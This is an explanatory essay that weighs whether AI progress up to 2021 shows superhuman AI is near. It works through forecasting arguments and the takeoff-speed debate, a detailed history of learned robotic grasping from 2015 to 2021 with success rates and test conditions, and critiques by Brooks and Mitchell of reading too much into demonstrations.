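# Does the Pace of AI Progress Show That Superhuman AI Is Near? The Evidence of 2021 and What Followed

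## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that can do tasks people use intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or planning a route. These systems improved quickly during the 2010s, and by 2021 researchers, forecasters and much of the public were arguing over how soon machines would surpass humans.

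*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (September 2021) records some of the progress people were arguing about. It is the second report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which convenes a panel of researchers every five years. The chapter *What are the most important advances in AI?* describes robot arms that could pick up randomly placed, overlapping objects at speeds practical for real use. It also describes programs that wrote news stories, poems and computer code that readers often could not tell from human work.

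Some people saw results like these and concluded that superhuman AI was close. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2021) explained that he had published dated predictions in 2018 because the press and the public kept deciding that whatever they feared or wanted was imminent, from the end of truck-driving jobs to a human refuge on Mars. In December 2021, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked in the BBC's Reith Lectures whether the public's fears of AI were well founded (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell*, 2021).

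### How the systems work

The robots that learned to grasp objects from experience and the programs that wrote prose both used neural networks. A *neural network* is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". It contains a great many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, and depending on how they are set, its output can be noise or nearly always right.

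*Training* is the search for a good setting of the network's numbers. A computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the correct answer, nudges every number in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. When people have labelled the examples with the correct answers, researchers call this supervised learning.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system without labelled answers. The system acts, often in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Training then makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The AI100 panel notes in *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* that the only reward for AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was winning or losing. This training produces a *policy*, the function that turns what a robot or program observes into its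 next action.

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts text. In the AI100 panel's example, a good model given "I really enjoyed reading your..." assigns a high probability to "book" and a low one to "bicycle". The text itself contains the correct next word, so developers can train on vast amounts of writing without anyone labeling it. The model produces prose by adding one likely word after another.

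Researchers compare systems using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand quiz questions scored by the number of correct answers. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the top systems all score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them, and someone has to write a harder one. In a *demonstration*, a system does one task under conditions chosen by its makers, as in a company's video of a robot arm emptying a bin.

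### Pace, distance and a reason to extrapolate

An argument from "this arm picked up an object it had never seen" to "superhuman AI is near" needs three more things. The first is a measured *pace*, which is how much a stated measure of capability changes per year. The second is an estimate of the *distance* between present ability and the target, on the same measure. The third is a reason to expect the pace to hold or rise until the systems have covered that distance.

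The last of these can greatly change the result even when the present score and pace are the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best system scores 40 on a test, the best humans score 90, and the system's score is rising by 5 points a year. At a steady pace, the system needs ten years to close the 50-point gap. If the yearly gain instead grows by a fifth every year, it needs about six. If the gain shrinks by a tenth every year, the system never catches up, because the gains run 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on, and their sum approaches 50 without reaching it.

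People seldom state the claim this neatly. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quoted one version in his August 2021 essay *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had gathered it from machine-learning experts. They said that AI could already see about as well as humans, understand written information and beat people at almost all strategy games. This list was growing fast, so they expected that larger models, trained on a broader range of problems, could bring "transformative AI" within a decade or two. Karnofsky used that phrase for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

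The growing list gives this argument only a rough pace of progress, since nobody had measured how large an advance each item was. Bigger models and broader training are reasons to expect that pace to continue. The argument includes no explicit estimate of how much progress was still needed to reach superhuman AI. Experts who expected a longer wait were looking at the same systems, and they challenged the argument on this point. They pointed out that these systems needed much more data than people do, could not apply what they had learned in a slightly different setting, and showed little causal reasoning. They inferred that several major breakthroughs were still needed.

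"Near" is also imprecise. In a series on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued against setting too high a burden of proof for the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century, partly because the century is already unusual in ways one can see without studying AI. That may be fair for a window of eighty years, but it gives much less support to a prediction of ten.

Arguments that the pace will continue usually start from the inputs to AI. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply the yearly growth rates of three inputs. Hardware improvements yield about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. The product is a little over eleven, which they round down to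 tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

Compute is an input, so its tenfold annual growth does not by itself tell us how fast capability grows. If each further step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the one before, capability advances one step a year. If capability rises in proportion to compute, it multiplies by ten every year. Genewein and colleagues leave open where between such extremes the truth lies. They note that AI systems could sharply increase the pace by speeding up AI research, but that mature fields tend to need ever more effort for the same progress. They warn that it is hard to measure early on which effect is stronger.

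Superintelligence might also arrive through a sudden jump in capability. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* that a slow "takeoff", a gradual passage to superintelligence, means that AI changes the world sooner, because large effects come before superintelligence does. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a writer on AI risk who expected a more abrupt change, called that phrasing disingenuous. He objected that slow-takeoff views usually put the large effects later when one counts from 2021, and earlier only when one counts back from superintelligence. Their disagreement about abruptness matters more here than the wording, because the measured pace of progress is evidence of when superintelligence will arrive if the approach is gradual, but years of careful measurement might give very little warning of an abrupt change.

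### Superhuman at what?

How near superhuman AI is also depends on what the term means. It can refer to *narrow* capability, which exceeds that of the best humans at one task, or *general* capability, which exceeds that of the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Chess programs had narrow superhuman ability by 1997. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. The AI100 panel still classified it as narrow AI because the trained program could only play Go, but noted that the method used to produce it was general. A narrow success can therefore be evidence about a method even when the resulting program is useless for anything else.

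Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the distinction into a grid of breadth against performance in 2023. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the upper performance levels for general systems in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than all humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, which lists the game programs AlphaZero and Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as narrow superhuman AI, and marks general superhuman AI as "not yet achieved".

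Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that breadth should not have just two values and propose five levels instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). This matters for measuring progress because a system that goes from one task to several hundred may show no change on a scale with only "narrow" and "general".

The grid's general column covers *non-physical* tasks, including learning new skills. A robot arm that grasped every object better than any person could would have a narrow superhuman capability, but that skill alone would not be progress toward the general kind. It could bear on general AI only through the learning method, with an argument that what worked for grasping will work for many other tasks.

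Even general targets vary a great deal in how capable the AI must be, so a date for one is not a date for the others. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them already. Their "artificial superintelligence" has to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Karnofsky was forecasting AI that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology.

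### One point or many

A demonstration shows that a system did something at least once, in a setting its makers chose. Estimating pace requires at least two measurements on the same scale, so one demonstration cannot show it, however striking. Several demonstrations do not show a trend either if each is of a different task. To put a grasping arm, a Go program and a language model on one scale, someone first has to decide how to weigh ability at one task against ability at another.

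A *trend* is many points on one scale. Karnofsky compares forecasting from a trend to watching a pan of water heat from 70 degrees Fahrenheit to 150. There are no bubbles yet, but anyone with a thermometer can see that the water will boil if it reaches 212. The comparison is good partly because it shows what was missing for AI. The cook has a thermometer and knows the boiling point, but Karnofsky thought experts would fiercely debate any scale of AI "impressiveness". He had often heard one researcher call a new result huge while another called it a minor advance.

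He wrote that it would be convenient if AI passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to a doctorate at regular intervals, but he saw no reason to count on it. Programs played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell pictures of dogs and cats apart. AI might instead match the abilities of insects, then mice, then monkeys, in which case signs of scientific talent might not appear until very near the end. Or it might master tasks that take a person one second, then ten seconds, and so on.

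Benchmarks provide a scale, and much of the case for rapid progress in 2021 rested on them, but it is hard to know what a score means. The AI100 panel reported that language models had reached superhuman levels on some question-answering benchmarks by exploiting accidental patterns in the test questions, and that the same models remained well below human competence on questions as people naturally ask them. It is even harder to tell from a benchmark how far AI still has to go. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing efforts to measure progress toward AGI do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

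Karnofsky preferred trends in underlying quantities such as the size and cost of AI models. People can measure these more precisely than ability and chart them over many years. But they are less direct evidence of what AI can do, so a forecaster who relies on them has to argue separately that a given amount of computation will produce a given capability.

### Why 2021

In 2021 the AI100 panel found that almost all the standard branches of AI had made major progress over the previous five years, but also that most types of robotic system were still confined to the lab. Robots had learned to grasp unfamiliar objects through trial and error, and the language models of 2019 to 2021 gave forecasters a new series of results to extrapolate.

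Some people also attached dates to their predictions. In March 2021, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and do assembly-line work within ten. The five-year forecast came due in March 2026. Brooks's predictions have dates as late as 2050, and he scores them publicly every January.

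Five years is also the interval at which AI100 reviews its earlier assessments. Peter Stone, who chaired its standing committee, told GeekWire that he expected future panels to return to the same questions each time. The 2021 panel had already revisited the optimism of 2016 about self-driving cars. It found that the rapid progress people had predicted towards full autonomy had not happened, and that the need for exceptional safety in complicated physical surroundings had made the problem harder and more expensive than they had expected.

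## How robots learned to grasp, 2015 to 2021

When the AI100 panel wrote about robot arms, researchers had been experimenting for about six years with *learned grasping*, in which a robot picks up objects using a policy trained on many attempts instead of hand-written rules. Teams reported success rates for picking up unfamiliar objects with real robots that ranged from 66% in 2015 to 96% in 2018. These figures are not directly comparable, because each team used its own robot, test objects and definition of success.

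### Why grasping is hard

Most of these robots had a gripper with two fingers that open and close like tongs. To pick something up, the robot has to move the fingers to a suitable spot and angle, close them and lift. Engineers could calculate a good grasp from physics if the robot had an exact model of the object and its position, but it usually has neither. Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Dex-Net 2.0*, trace the difficulty to imprecise sensors and motors, which leave the robot uncertain about an object's shape, position, material and mass.

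Any of several unknowns can make a robot's grasp fail. A camera shows only the near side of an object, so the robot often has to guess the shape of the surface where one finger will close. Friction determines whether the fingers hold or slide, but it isn't visible in a picture. A hammer gripped in the middle of its handle tips over because most of its weight is in the head. Touching an object can also move it, as when a finger brushes a ball too early and sends it rolling. In a full bin, objects hide one another and leave little room for the fingers.

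In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), Pinto and Gupta trained a neural network to grasp using labels that a robot produced by trying to pick objects up. They gave two reasons for not having people mark good grasp points in photographs instead. People can hold most objects in so many ways that nobody could mark them all, so an unmarked spot may still be a good one. People also tend to mark the part meant for holding, such as the handle of a cup, even when other places would work just as well. The largest hand-labelled collection at the time had only about a thousand images, each of a single object.

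### Hundreds of thousands of attempts

At Carnegie Mellon University, Pinto and Gupta used Baxter, a two-armed robot whose gripper opened to 7.5 cm and closed only to 3.7 cm. They scattered objects over a white tabletop and left the robot running for 8 to 10 hours a day. Baxter moved its gripper to a random point near an object, turned it to a random angle, closed it and raised it 20 cm. A force sensor then detected whether the gripper held anything. Only 8% of these random attempts succeeded. After 700 hours, the dataset held about 50,000 attempts on 150 objects.

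The network they trained on these attempts takes a small patch of the camera image and scores 18 gripper angles, ten degrees apart, by how likely a grasp at the centre of the patch is to succeed. Pinto and Gupta then let the network choose about 7,300 of the attempts, of which 38% succeeded, and trained it further on the results.

Pinto and Gupta's best-known figure, 79.5%, is the accuracy with which their network predicted whether recorded grasp attempts had succeeded. The test used about 3,000 attempts on 15 objects that were not in the training data. Half the attempts had succeeded, so guessing would score 50%. A hand-written rule that favoured the narrowest side of the object and avoided very thin objects scored 62%.

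When Baxter used the network to pick things up, it lifted new objects in 66% of attempts and familiar ones in 73%. These rates don't follow directly from the network's prediction accuracy. The robot tries only grasps with very high scores, which should make success more likely than on an average attempt, but the arm can miss by a few millimetres, and the object can slip or be too wide for the gripper. Baxter needed 26 attempts on average to clear ten objects from the table.

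Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, collected sixteen times as much data. Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms at Google made more than 800,000 grasp attempts, while people only switched the machines on and swapped the objects in the bins. The arms started with random motions, which produced about half the data and succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the objects. The rest came from attempts guided by the latest version of the network, which the team updated four times during collection.

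Google's system also used feedback during the grasp, which Baxter did not. Baxter took one picture, chose a grasp and carried it out without taking another, which engineers call *open-loop* control. Google's network took the current camera image and a proposed gripper movement, and predicted the probability that making the movement and then closing the fingers would grasp an object. Two to five times a second, the controller searched for the movement most likely to succeed, so the arm could correct an error or follow an object that had shifted. This is *closed-loop* control. The gripper closed when closing immediately was at least 90% as likely to succeed as making the best available movement first.

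Levine and colleagues tested the system on household and office objects that were not in the training data. It succeeded in 80% of 100 attempts when each object was returned to the bin after it was grasped. An open-loop version trained on the same data succeeded 57% of the time, a hand-engineered system with a depth camera 65%, and random motions 31%. Returning objects lets a robot pick the easy ones repeatedly, so the team also tested the system without putting objects back, and it succeeded in 82.5% of 120 attempts.

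Levine and colleagues also retrained the network on parts of the data. In the bin-emptying test, the failure rate was 47.5% with roughly the first eighth of the data, 36.7% with a quarter, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of it. These results show a trend on a single measure, but across amounts of data rather than years. Part of the gain may come from better data, because the later attempts were longer and more often successful. The researchers did not expect the system to work well on robots that differed much from theirs, or on shelves or in narrow compartments, since every training attempt had taken place on a flat surface.

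### Practice objects that never existed

Robot time is expensive, so Mahler and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced physical grasp attempts with calculated ones. They took 3D computer models of 1,500 objects and sampled up to 100 grasps on each. Using the physics of contact, they computed whether each grasp would hold if the friction or the position of the object or gripper differed slightly from what the robot expected. They then generated depth images of the objects, which record a distance at each pixel instead of a colour, and added noise to imitate a real sensor. This gave them 6.7 million training examples.

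To pick up an object, the program generated several hundred possible finger placements, the network estimated how robust each one was, and the robot carried out the one with the highest estimate. Planning took 0.8 seconds. Each object lay alone on a table, so the robot didn't have to deal with clutter. It had a 93% success rate on eight objects that the team had chosen for their awkward shapes and included in the training data.

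Mahler and colleagues also reported 99% precision on 40 new household objects, meaning that 68 of the 69 grasps the network rated as robust worked. Precision leaves out every grasp the network rated as doubtful, so it can be near 100% even if the robot often finds no grasp that the network rates as robust.

The models in Dex-Net 2.0 represented plausible objects. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (Tobin, Biewald and colleagues, 2017) tested whether practice objects had to be plausible. *Domain randomization* means randomly varying every feature of a simulation that should not matter to the task. The network then cannot learn to depend on any one setting, and the real world may look like just another variation.

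Tobin and colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, applied this idea to shape. They cut more than 40,000 computer models into over 400,000 pieces, then joined up to 15 randomly scaled pieces into an object resembling nothing in particular. They built a million scenes this way and simulated 2,000 grasps in each. A network trained on these shapes picked up realistic, unfamiliar objects in 92% of simulated attempts. One trained on realistic models scored 93%, though realistic models had a clear advantage when the training sets were smaller.

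A real robot succeeded on 24 of 30 objects (80%), using a simpler version of the system, which had scored 89% in simulation. With only 30 attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate between about 63% and 90%. Some of the failures came from gaps in the simulation. The robot failed on a transparent lid, which the depth camera could not measure properly, and on a hammer, probably because the simulated objects never combined heavy and light parts.

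### QT-Opt, step by step

The 96% comes from *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), in which a team mainly from Google used seven robot arms. The earlier Google system had scored each movement by whether a grasp at the end of it would succeed, so it could not account for how pushing an object first, or separating it from its neighbours, would make a later grasp easier. QT-Opt used reinforcement learning to score each movement by what could follow from it.

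The robot repeats a short cycle, up to 20 times per attempt:

1. A camera behind the arm takes a colour picture of the bin. The system adds two facts, whether the gripper is open and how high it is above the floor of the bin.
2. The program draws 64 random candidate actions. Each one is a small movement and rotation of the gripper, possibly with a command to open it, close it or end the attempt.
3. A neural network, the *value function*, scores each candidate by the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.
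4. The program keeps the best six, draws 64 new candidates that resemble them, and scores those too. The robot executes the best one, and the cycle starts again with a new picture.

When the attempt ends, the arm moves out of view and the camera photographs the bin. The robot then drops anything it is holding and takes a second picture. If the two pictures differ, the gripper must have held something, and the attempt earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0. Each step before the end reduces the reward by 0.05, to encourage the robot to finish quickly.

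This reward comes only at the end, so training has to pass it back to the earlier actions. For each recorded action, the network learns to output a target value:

target = reward now + 0.9 × (value of the best action in the next picture)

Suppose the robot nudges a block away from its neighbours and the best action from the new position has a value of 0.8. The nudge carries a penalty of 0.05, so its target is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.67. If leaving the block where it was would have led to a value of 0.3, the network learns to assign the nudge a higher value, although no one rewarded nudging. Kalashnikov and colleagues saw the trained robots break up a block puzzle before grasping a piece, knock over a ketchup bottle to get a better hold, and go after a ball that had rolled away. When the experimenters pushed a tennis ball out from between the fingers, QT-Opt still picked it up in 28 of 38 attempts,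 compared with 4 of 25 for the older method.

A simple hand-written program made the first attempts, because robots moving purely at random would almost never have earned a reward. The program succeeded 15% to 30% of the time, and the learned policy took over data collection once its own success rate reached 50%. The robots made 580,000 attempts on roughly 1,000 objects, in about 800 robot hours spread over four months.

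Training on this stored data alone gave a success rate of 87% on new objects. The team then let the robots practise with the current policy, sent them an updated network every ten minutes, and mixed the new attempts with the stored data. After about 28,000 more grasps, the rate was 96%. The review *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), four of whom had worked on QT-Opt, gives the success rate from stored data alone as 86%.

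Kalashnikov and colleagues offer a likely explanation for why 28,000 further attempts helped so much after 580,000. The stored data shows only the results of actions that earlier policies took. The network has to extrapolate for other actions, and some of its scores will be far too high. A program that always looks for the highest score tends to pick these mistakes. When the robot acts on one, the grasp fails, and the failure adds training data where the network most needs correcting. In another experiment consistent with this explanation, they limited overestimation by training with the lower of two value estimates instead of relying on one, and success with stored data alone rose from 63% to 81%.

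The 96% success rate comes from 714 attempts, 102 by each robot, with every object put back in the bin. The team reviewed the 28 failures and found that three were successes that the picture comparison had missed. Emptying a bin was harder. Given 30 attempts to remove 28 objects, a robot succeeded in 88% of the first 20 but 76% of all 30, which implies that only about half of the last ten succeeded. By then the bin held mostly small things, and a little black lock kept getting stuck in a corner where the gripper could not reach it. The older Google method, which the team ran for comparison, scored 78% when objects were put back and 72% over 30 attempts at emptying the bin, so QT-Opt's lead fell from 18 points to 4 in the harder test.

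### The hand and the Rubik's Cube

A gripper that works like tongs can hold an object but can hardly turn it over. In 2018 OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to rotate a block in its palm until a requested side faced the right way. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the same hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, which is harder because its moving parts jam when they are slightly out of line.

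As with the block, all the training took place in simulation. The hand's earlier policy had depended on months of manual work to choose how much to vary friction, size and the other simulated conditions, and it was fragile. In 2018 it reached an average of 18.8 requested positions in a row, out of a maximum of 50, before dropping the block or running out of time. When the team ran the same policy again in 2019, it averaged 4.0. They suspected that changes to the hardware and the simulation since 2018 had caused the decline.

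*Automatic domain randomization* replaced the manual choice of ranges. Training starts in a single simulated world whose settings match measurements of the real robot. The program regularly sets one condition, such as friction, to the edge of its current range, then widens the range if the policy does well there and narrows it if the policy does badly. This keeps the policy training on conditions near the limit of what it can handle. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8), and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. On the block task, the best policy trained this way averaged 32 positions in a row.

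The policy also has a memory of the current trial, and in simulated tests it used this memory to adapt. Its first turn of the whole cube took about 5.6 seconds, and later ones took about 4. When the experimenters erased the memory partway through, the policy slowed down and then recovered.

A separate network estimated the cube's position from three cameras. A version trained without randomization misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulated pictures and 129 degrees in real ones, which made it useless. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulated pictures and 7.8 degrees in real ones.

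An ordinary program, the Kociemba solver, computed the moves that would solve the puzzle, and the robot learned only to carry them out. Akkaya and colleagues say that finding the solution was not the problem they were working on. The solver's moves became two kinds of instruction for the hand, to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube to bring a different face to the top. The learned policy moved the fingers to carry out each instruction. Training the policy took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, spread over several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

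In the main test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier for the staff to set up. The team chose one scramble at random and used it in all ten trials. The scramble required 43 successful instructions, 26 of them face turns, and completing at least 22 instructions counted as half. The best policy completed at least half the scramble in six of the ten trials and all of it in two. Policies with hand-chosen randomization never reached half.

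These results also relied on a special cube that transmitted the angles of its faces by radio. When the cameras had to measure these angles too, the hand completed half the scramble in two trials but never completed all of it. Even in these trials, a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and each centre sticker on the cube had a corner cut off to help the cameras.

A 20% success rate over 43 steps in a row requires a success rate of about 96% at each step, if every step is equally likely to succeed and independent of the others. A robot that seldom fails at one step can therefore still fail most jobs with many steps. The full scramble is also close to the worst case, since almost every position of the cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns. Half the scramble corresponds to a cube that needs 15 quarter turns.

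The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand had not been trained under any of these conditions, but it still managed several moves each time. These tests suggest that it was robust, but the team did not measure how often it failed in them.

### The same objects for every method

We can't tell from these experiments which method was best, because the robots and objects differed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this problem in *REPLAB* with a benchmark that included the robot itself. For about $2,000, a laboratory could build an identical cell with a small arm, a camera and an enclosed workspace. The researchers argued that software now limited robots more than hardware did, since people operating robot arms by remote control could already do much harder tasks than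 the arms could do on their own.

They compared five methods. Two chose grasps largely at random near an object, and a third used a simple geometric rule, closing the gripper across the object's longest axis. The other two were neural networks trained on 92,000 random attempts. One used a small patch of the image, as Pinto and Gupta's network did, and the other used the whole image, as Levine and colleagues' did. Each method had 60 attempts to clear 20 toys.

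The patch network did best on toys from the training set, clearing them all in two of three runs. The geometric rule came second, ahead of the whole-image network. All five methods did worse on 20 new toys with more complicated shapes. The rule assumed simple rounded shapes, and the networks had been trained only on simple toys, which Yang and colleagues had chosen so that random attempts would succeed often enough to learn from. Even the fastest run in the whole comparison needed more than 40 attempts to pick up 20 objects.

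This is well below what the original teams had reported, but it does not refute their results. The whole-image network had about a ninth of the data that Levine and colleagues had collected, and it chose a grasp once instead of correcting it as the arm moved. The arm was also cheap and less precise, and the comparison did not include QT-Opt. Still, a learned method could lose to a one-line geometric rule when data was limited. More data of the same sort seemed unlikely to help much, since doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 attempts raised the patch network's prediction accuracy on familiar toys only from 64.4% to 64.8%. A trained network also did not carry over directly to an otherwise identical cell with new lighting or a new background. Yang and colleagues expected it to need about 4,000 new attempts there, or a day and a half of practice.

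### What each experiment held fixed

In their 2020 review, Ibarz and colleagues still listed grasping among the most significant open problems in robotics, two years after QT-Opt reached a 96% success rate. They noted that their robots had reached into a bin from directly above, which made the task safer and simpler. Every other team had also narrowed the problem in some way.

| Experiment | Gripper and objects | Workspace and lighting | What counted as success | What the authors claimed |
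|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | Two fingers, opening 3.7 to 7.5 cm; 150 training objects | White tabletop, vertical grasps | Lifting the object 20 cm | Large-scale trial and error is feasible and generalizes to new objects |
| Levine and colleagues | Two flexible fingers; objects 4 to 20 cm long | Bins with sloped sides; camera angle and lighting varied between robots | Fingers more than 1 cm apart after closing, or a change in the bin after a drop | Continuous feedback lets a robot grasp new objects and correct mistakes |
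| Mahler and colleagues | Two parallel fingers, opening 5 cm; mostly rigid objects | One object at a time on a table, depth camera | For the 99%, a working grasp among those the network rated robust | Synthetic data alone can train a planner for real objects |
| Tobin and colleagues | Two fingers, opening about 10 cm; 30 real test objects | One object at a time, depth camera directly above | Lifting the object (by 30 cm in simulation) | Random shapes train a network about as well as realistic ones |
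| Kalashnikov and colleagues | Two fingers; new objects from very small to fairly large | Bin, grasps from above, fixed camera position | A change in the bin after the robot drops the object | Reinforcement learning from images scales up and generalizes to new objects |
| Akkaya and colleagues | Five-fingered hand; one cube | Enclosed cage with cameras and motion capture | 22 or 43 instructions without a drop or a delay of over 128 seconds | Training only in simulation can solve a manipulation problem of unprecedented complexity |
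| Yang and colleagues | Two fingers, opening 1 to 3 cm; small toys with at least one workable grasp | Enclosed cell, vertical grasps, controlled or natural light | Holding the object for two seconds after the lift | A cheap standard robot allows repeatable comparisons, and existing methods have much room to improve |

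## What a single demonstration can and cannot show

The teams in the grasping experiments counted their robots' failures and described the bins, cameras and objects they used. Someone who has only watched a video of the arm knows none of this and has to guess what else the robot can do. In his 2017 MIT Technology Review essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks argued that people guess as they would about another person, and so expect far too much.

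### Performance and competence

Brooks distinguishes *performance*, the particular thing a person or machine has done, from *competence*, the wider ability we expect to lie behind it. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us clear directions, we assume they can also tell us how to pay on the bus. With people we are usually right, because such abilities tend to go together. Someone who says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that nobody can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer questions at all.

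The ketchup bottle in QT-Opt is a similar case. A person who can lift a bottle out of a bin can nearly always open it and pour from it too. Google's robots had practised only lifting, so lifting the bottle was no evidence that they could do either.

Brooks had used chess to make the point in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015). Programs on ordinary laptops could outplay every human, but they could not explain why a move was good, and they could teach people only by playing against them. He later extended the argument in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, writing that people are tempted to assume a fluent language model can do everything a fluent person can, and that a human-shaped robot can do everything a human can.

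This is a good argument against inferring many abilities from one, but it does not show how long the others will take to arrive. Within about six years of the 2017 essay, models that accept both pictures and text could answer the Frisbee questions.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) asks why people have overestimated AI so many times. She goes back to 1958, when the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, write and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem, and in the 1970s governments sharply cut AI funding.

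Mitchell blames such episodes partly on four fallacies. One is the belief that narrow and general intelligence are on one continuum, so that any advance on a narrow task brings general AI closer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, though climbing could only ever bring it slightly closer.

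Another fallacy is to assume that tasks are as hard for machines as they are for people. *Moravec's paradox*, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers reached adult level at draughts and intelligence tests comparatively easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec's explanation was that evolution had refined our senses and movements over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. We see and handle things so well that we do not notice how difficult these tasks are.

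The paradox implies that how impressive a demonstration looks is a poor guide to how much progress it shows. People tend to overestimate the advance in a win at Go and underestimate the advance in picking up an unfamiliar cup. The paradox is less useful for predicting what will be hard for machines next. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but language models were doing it well within two years.

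Mitchell takes the name of her third fallacy, *wishful mnemonics*, from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 McDermott complained about researchers who gave part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell has the same worry about the word "learning" and about benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension". A child who has learned to grasp can do it in another room, but Yang and colleagues expected their grasping network to need about 4,000 new attempts after a change of lighting or background.

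The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell points to evidence that human thought, even about abstract things, draws on the systems for sensing and moving. She also doubts that anyone could separate intelligence from emotion and common sense to build a purely rational machine. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a reply posted online soon afterward, calls this the weakest part of the paper. It argues that even if the body contributes to thinking, a machine might need 2, 10 or 100 times more computation to make up for it, which would not matter in the long run. It also argues that the link between human reasoning and emotion does not show that a machine needs both.

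Mitchell had also presented her argument at a workshop. The workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), includes the comment that it would be hasty to dismiss such human traits as quirks, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree. No experiment available in 2021 could settle this. The first three fallacies, which bear most directly on demonstrations, do not depend on the answer.

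### Takes, film sets and hidden operators

Brooks and Mitchell mostly discuss machines that really did what people saw them do, but a video may not reliably show even that. A writer at the newsletter Second Thoughts warns that a video might show the only success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot handle, with cuts that hide how slow it is.

Selection alone can make an unreliable system look reliable. Suppose a robot succeeds in only 3% of attempts and its makers film 100 of them. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%, and a video of that success could look just like one of a robot that never fails.

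A person may also be doing some of the machine's work. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* describes a large retailer's shops where customers could pick things up and walk out without passing a till. People in India spent an hour or more on each customer, watching the video repeatedly to see what had gone into the basket. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) reports that Tesla apparently had people steer the robots that served drinks at a 2024 event. The Star's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2025) describes a plan by the company 1X to have employees remotely control its home robots when the robots can't do a task themselves. Remote control shows that a robot's joints and motors are good enough for a task, but not whether its policy, the software that chooses its actions, could do the task.

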